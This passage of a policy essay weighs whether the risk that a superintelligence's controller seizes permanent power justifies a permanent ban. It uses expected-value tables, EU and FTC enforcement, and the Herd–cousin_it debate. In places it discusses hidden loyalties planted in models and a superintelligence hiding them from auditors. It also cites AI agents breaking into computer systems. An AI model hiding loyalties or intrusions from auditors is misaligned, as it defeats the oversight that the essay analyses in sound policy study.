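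Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Fines or court orders would make the accord harder for a company to ignore. But if only the president's appointees could enforce it, they could use it to reward loyal companies and punish the rest.

The government can already force AI companies to disclose some information. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. This could uncover secret projects, although consumer law was not designed to stop a coup. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to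 AI companies. His investigation is therefore better evidence that the government can check companies than that anyone is checking the president.

The companies have power over the government too, because officials depend on them for information. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech* reports a warning that the government will have to rely on developers' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. The fictional council in the Apex scenario had the same problem.

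The European Commission is harder for an American company to influence. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models by demanding information, testing models and restricting their sale in Europe. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is a serious penalty for an ordinary business but small compared with the value of unchecked power. The rules also exempt AI used only for military or national security purposes, so they would not restrain a president's use of military AI.

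Outside evaluators could learn more if they worked inside the companies. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The evaluators might see unreleased models and notice if only a few people could use the best ones. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, so they would be a stronger check if they had to tell a court, a legislature or the public whenever they lost access.

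### What today's models cannot show

None of this tests the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, in which a controller needs almost nobody. In 2026, AI companies still needed engineers, customers and electricity suppliers, and governments still needed soldiers and officials. The accord and the investigation show how these institutions deal with one another while they depend on people, but not whether a court order would still work against such a controller.

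The year's accidents are also misleading evidence of how governments would respond to an obedient superintelligence. Baker Botts reports that enforcement pressure grew after AI agents broke into computer systems, most notably at Hugging Face. An aligned superintelligence would not cause such accidents, so governments would lose the warnings that prompted them to act. Its controller could prepare for a takeover without any public incident to alert them.

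The audits of hidden behaviour are similarly limited, because researchers planted the behaviour in models much weaker than a superintelligence and the most successful auditors could inspect everything. A superintelligence might hide a loyalty far more skilfully. Auditors with equally capable AI might still find it, but a controller who restricted the best system to a small group would have no reason to lend it to auditors.

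## Does the case for a permanent ban need a decisive advantage?

Nobody knows whether the controller of a superintelligence could overcome every rival and every domestic check on its power. Advocates of a permanent ban might reply that their case doesn't depend on the answer, because it would be enough to show a small chance of permanent domination, rule by a handful of controllers, or a brief advantage that its holder uses to secure permanent power. These premises are easier to defend than the prediction of a decisive advantage, but it is harder to justify a permanent ban with them.

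### A small chance of an enormous loss

People insure their homes against fires they don't expect. Similar reasoning can support a ban even if domination is unlikely. Let p be the chance that building superintelligence ends in permanent domination, D how bad that would be, and B how good superintelligence would be otherwise, all compared with a world that never builds it. A ban that works perfectly is then better than building if

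p · D > (1 − p) · B

| Chance of permanent domination | A perfect ban is better if D is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × B |
| 10% | 9 × B |
| 5% | 19 × B |
| 1% | 99 × B |

If a controller had an independent 40% chance of completing each of the five tasks needed for domination, p would be about 1% (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Someone who accepted that figure would support the ban only if they thought domination was more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. That view isn't absurd, because a tyranny that does the same harm every year does 100 times as much over 5,000 years as over 50. The expected-loss argument therefore depends heavily on permanence, and is far weaker if rivals or rebels could end the domination within a generation.

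### What a ban would give up

The benefits could also be very large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) · 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit on x would be 33%.

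Bostrom's x is a risk of extinction. People might survive domination, so the result depends on how good or bad their lives would be. Suppose a ruler kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a good year is good. Launching would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a ruler were below about 49%. If each year were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 9%. On either assumption, a 1% chance of such a ruler would not justify a ban.

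The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the approach in Bostrom's paper and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, though an older argument of his, described in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, includes them. According to that argument, if humanity could eventually settle space and support more than 10²³ lives, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than the billions of lives that faster progress might save.

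That argument supports a long delay, because a century or two would be a small loss compared with such a future. It doesn't clearly support a permanent ban. If people could not settle space without superintelligence, a permanent ban might lose nearly as much as a permanent tyranny would.

### A ban that might fail

The table assumes that nobody breaks the ban. Suppose domination counts as −1,000, the benefits count as +20, and building openly carries a 5% chance of domination. Building is then worth −31 on average (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000), so a perfect ban, worth 0, is better.

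Now suppose the ban might fail because somebody builds superintelligence in secret. The builder would have no close rival, so the chance of domination might be 30%, which makes failure worth −286. The ban is then better than building openly only if its chance of failing is below about 11%. To stay below 11% over a century, the ban would need a yearly chance of failure of no more than about one in 900, and a permanent ban would need an even lower one.

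The 30% matters a great deal. If a secret project were no more dangerous than an open one, even an unreliable ban would help. A ban that broke down after 50 years would also give people 50 years to prepare.

### Rule by a few

If rivals keep pace, several controllers might each command a superintelligence without any having a decisive advantage over the others, but most people could still end up with no say. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress Forethought note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, compares arrangements by how many people they represent. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. By that measure, a world run by ten people is much closer to autocracy than to democracy.

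In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a written debate with Seth Herd, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it argues that competition between controllers could make life worse for everyone else. A controller who spends resources on ordinary people has less left for competing with the others, so the winners will probably be those who care least about people. But people could also flee from one controller to another, and controllers could overthrow one another, so such a world might be less permanent than one with a single ruler.

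Concentration of power could also arise without anyone breaking a rule. Developers train their systems to refuse forbidden requests, such as help with building a bomb. Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* that these safeguards won't prevent concentration of power, because it results from using AI in permitted ways.

Leicht (2026), in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, describes a similar fate for the 193 countries without a leading AI developer. He thinks they could keep getting richer while losing influence until, even without a war, they were subject to the wishes of the AI powers. He sees early signs of this. When Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, all of them were in the United States, and the American government intervened when the company wanted to expand access. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start.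 Leicht expects such delays to compound, and each month would matter more if AI progress sped up.

Countries could keep some influence by supplying what the leaders in AI need, such as Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips or German manufacturing skill. Leicht says none of these positions will last, however. He recommends bargaining for access to the best AI, for example by hosting American data centres, and warns that countries that try to shut it out will fall further behind.

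His essay gives good reasons to fear that a country could become dependent without being conquered, but not good reasons to ban superintelligence. A country that grows richer while losing influence has suffered a real loss, but few people would call that loss 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. The country might also regain some influence if its products became scarce again.

### Making a brief advantage permanent

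A lead of a few months could matter for centuries if the leader used it to stop everyone else from catching up. Forethought describes how the first project to match human abilities might become a world government without anyone planning it. The obvious choice to decide whom the system obeys is the project's governing board, which would then also control every later system. A large enough intelligence explosion would give the board a decisive advantage, at least for a while. It might sabotage other projects, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or claim space resources before anyone caught up. The board could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, calls this danger "a global, perpetual monopoly on power".

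This version of the argument needs only a short advantage, but the advantage still has to be decisive while it lasts. A leader who can't disarm a nuclear power or cripple every serious rival can't make a lead of a few months permanent this way. A controller might find it easier to do so at home, against opponents with no advanced AI.

The controller's rule could last without being perfectly secure. A regime with a 2% annual risk of falling has practically no chance of surviving 1,000 years, but one with a 0.01% annual risk would have about a 90% chance. Obedient AI could remove some of the usual causes of collapse, since copies of a loyal system don't grow old or mutiny. But it might not stop the ruler's heirs from fighting over who commands it.

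### From "dangerous now" to "never"

If domination would follow only when the leader's rivals were far behind and its institutions were weak, the danger would pass once rivals caught up or institutions improved. The premise would then support a moratorium only until then. Rivals with equally good systems might protect other countries, but each country would still need strong institutions to protect its own citizens.

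Forethought's note suggests what safer conditions might look like. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government can take it over, but if one did, its chief executive or largest shareholders would rule. They prefer a project run by several democratic governments, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. They would leave other countries out of the decisions, partly because 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

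Each member's share of the vote would be fixed from the start, so that no country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and countries outside it would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly. The planned coalition would have most of the world's military power and the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would find it harder to restrain than any single country. Nearly all restraint would have to come from its members checking one another. Forethought also doesn't explain who could make the members renegotiate when the arrangement expired, if most of them preferred to keep it.

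An advocate of a permanent ban can reply that nobody could verify such conditions in advance, and that a mistake would be irreversible. Suppose one proposed project in five is safe from abuse, and inspectors judge correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100 projects, they would approve 19 of the 20 safe ones and 4 of the 80 unsafe ones, so about one approved project in six would be unsafe. Inspectors also can't check what the people in charge will want in 20 years. Regulators can usually withdraw a dangerous product, but a controller with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

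This is a strong argument for waiting, but not for a permanent ban. If inspectors learned to reject all but one in 1,000 unsafe projects, fewer than 1% of approved projects would be unsafe. Waiting also does irreversible harm because, as Bostrom points out, 170,000 people die every day. In his model, when safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Waiting forever is best only if the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls. A ban advocate might say that abuse of power is such a case, because making a system more obedient doesn't make its controller better. But better institutions might still reduce that risk, and the advocate would have to rule this out.

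The advocate has a stronger argument that good conditions might not last. If the safeguards around a superintelligence had a 1% chance of failing each year, they would have a 63% chance of failing within a century. A ban can fail in the same way, so the choice depends partly on whether a ban or shared control would be more likely to last. The partners in a shared project could use superintelligence to watch one another, but under a ban, governments would have a better chance of stopping a violator before anyone had superintelligence to use against them.

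Even the best-known campaigners for a ban don't clearly want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

### Does somebody need this power?

A critic of the ban could accept that command of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be decisive and argue that somebody needs such power to keep everyone else safe. Herd argues this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He expects AI to let many people invent devastating weapons, and an attacker would need only one that defenders couldn't counter. For example, if 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance per year of using such a weapon, there would be a 63% chance each year that at least one would. Herd thinks preventing this would take surveillance so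 thorough that whoever ran it would hold ultimate power anyway.

In their debate, cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons. Someone else's AI could find a cure for an engineered virus, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. But as a commenter on the debate objects, defences would have to keep up with every dangerous weapon that AI might put within reach of a small group.

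A ban avoids the choice between giving superintelligence to a few people and giving it to everyone. Herd and cousin_it say they would be happy not to build it. But whoever enforced the ban would need power too. A reader commenting in the online magazine Persuasion writes that attempts to eliminate ultimate power often seem to recreate an ultimate authority elsewhere. Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. He adds that an exemption for national security could drive AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

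In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say a ban today could leave ordinary life unaffected, but in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop. Policing every laptop would be far more intrusive than policing data centres. To keep the ban enforceable, they would therefore also stop research on chips and algorithms that could make laptop development possible.

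Enforcing a ban would still give officials much less power than a superintelligence would give its controller. Inspectors who can close a data centre depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, and several governments could share the enforcement. An exemption for national security would largely defeat the ban's purpose, because the institutions best able to dominate others could keep working towards superintelligence.

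### Could a ruler use the power well?

Herd also argues that a single ruler would probably govern well. He thinks past rulers caused so much suffering mainly because they competed for wealth, feared rebellion and got bad information. Leopold II's regime brutalised the Congolese to obtain rubber. A Soviet official who promised to triple his region's meat production slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd expects that most people would become kinder after centuries of living this securely. He puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90% to 99%, and of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%.

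cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who was good to the Belgians while he mistreated the Congolese, over whom his power was far greater. A ruler who needed nothing from his subjects might impose a religion on them, or replace them with creatures he liked better. He might also never hear honest advice, because rulers tend to prefer advisers who agree with them and could order an AI to do the same. A commenter on the debate compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and so never has to grow up.

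Herd's evidence is thin, as he admits. Nobody has ever held absolute and secure power, and he says everything he knows about Russian serfdom, his main historical example, came from asking AI models. He thinks probably fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people were like this and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to win power, about 9% of rulers would be sadistic.

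A ban could be justified even if Herd's estimates are right. Suppose superintelligence were certain to put one person in charge permanently. By the formula above, a 1% chance of a horrible ruler would justify a perfect ban if that outcome were more than 99 times as bad as a good ruler would be good. At a 10% chance, it would need to be more than nine times as bad. Herd himself thinks it would be safer not to build such systems until people understand them better.

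According to the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed, people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree however well that person treats them. Anyone who accepts this theory must see some loss in every permanent dictatorship, including those that Herd considers good.
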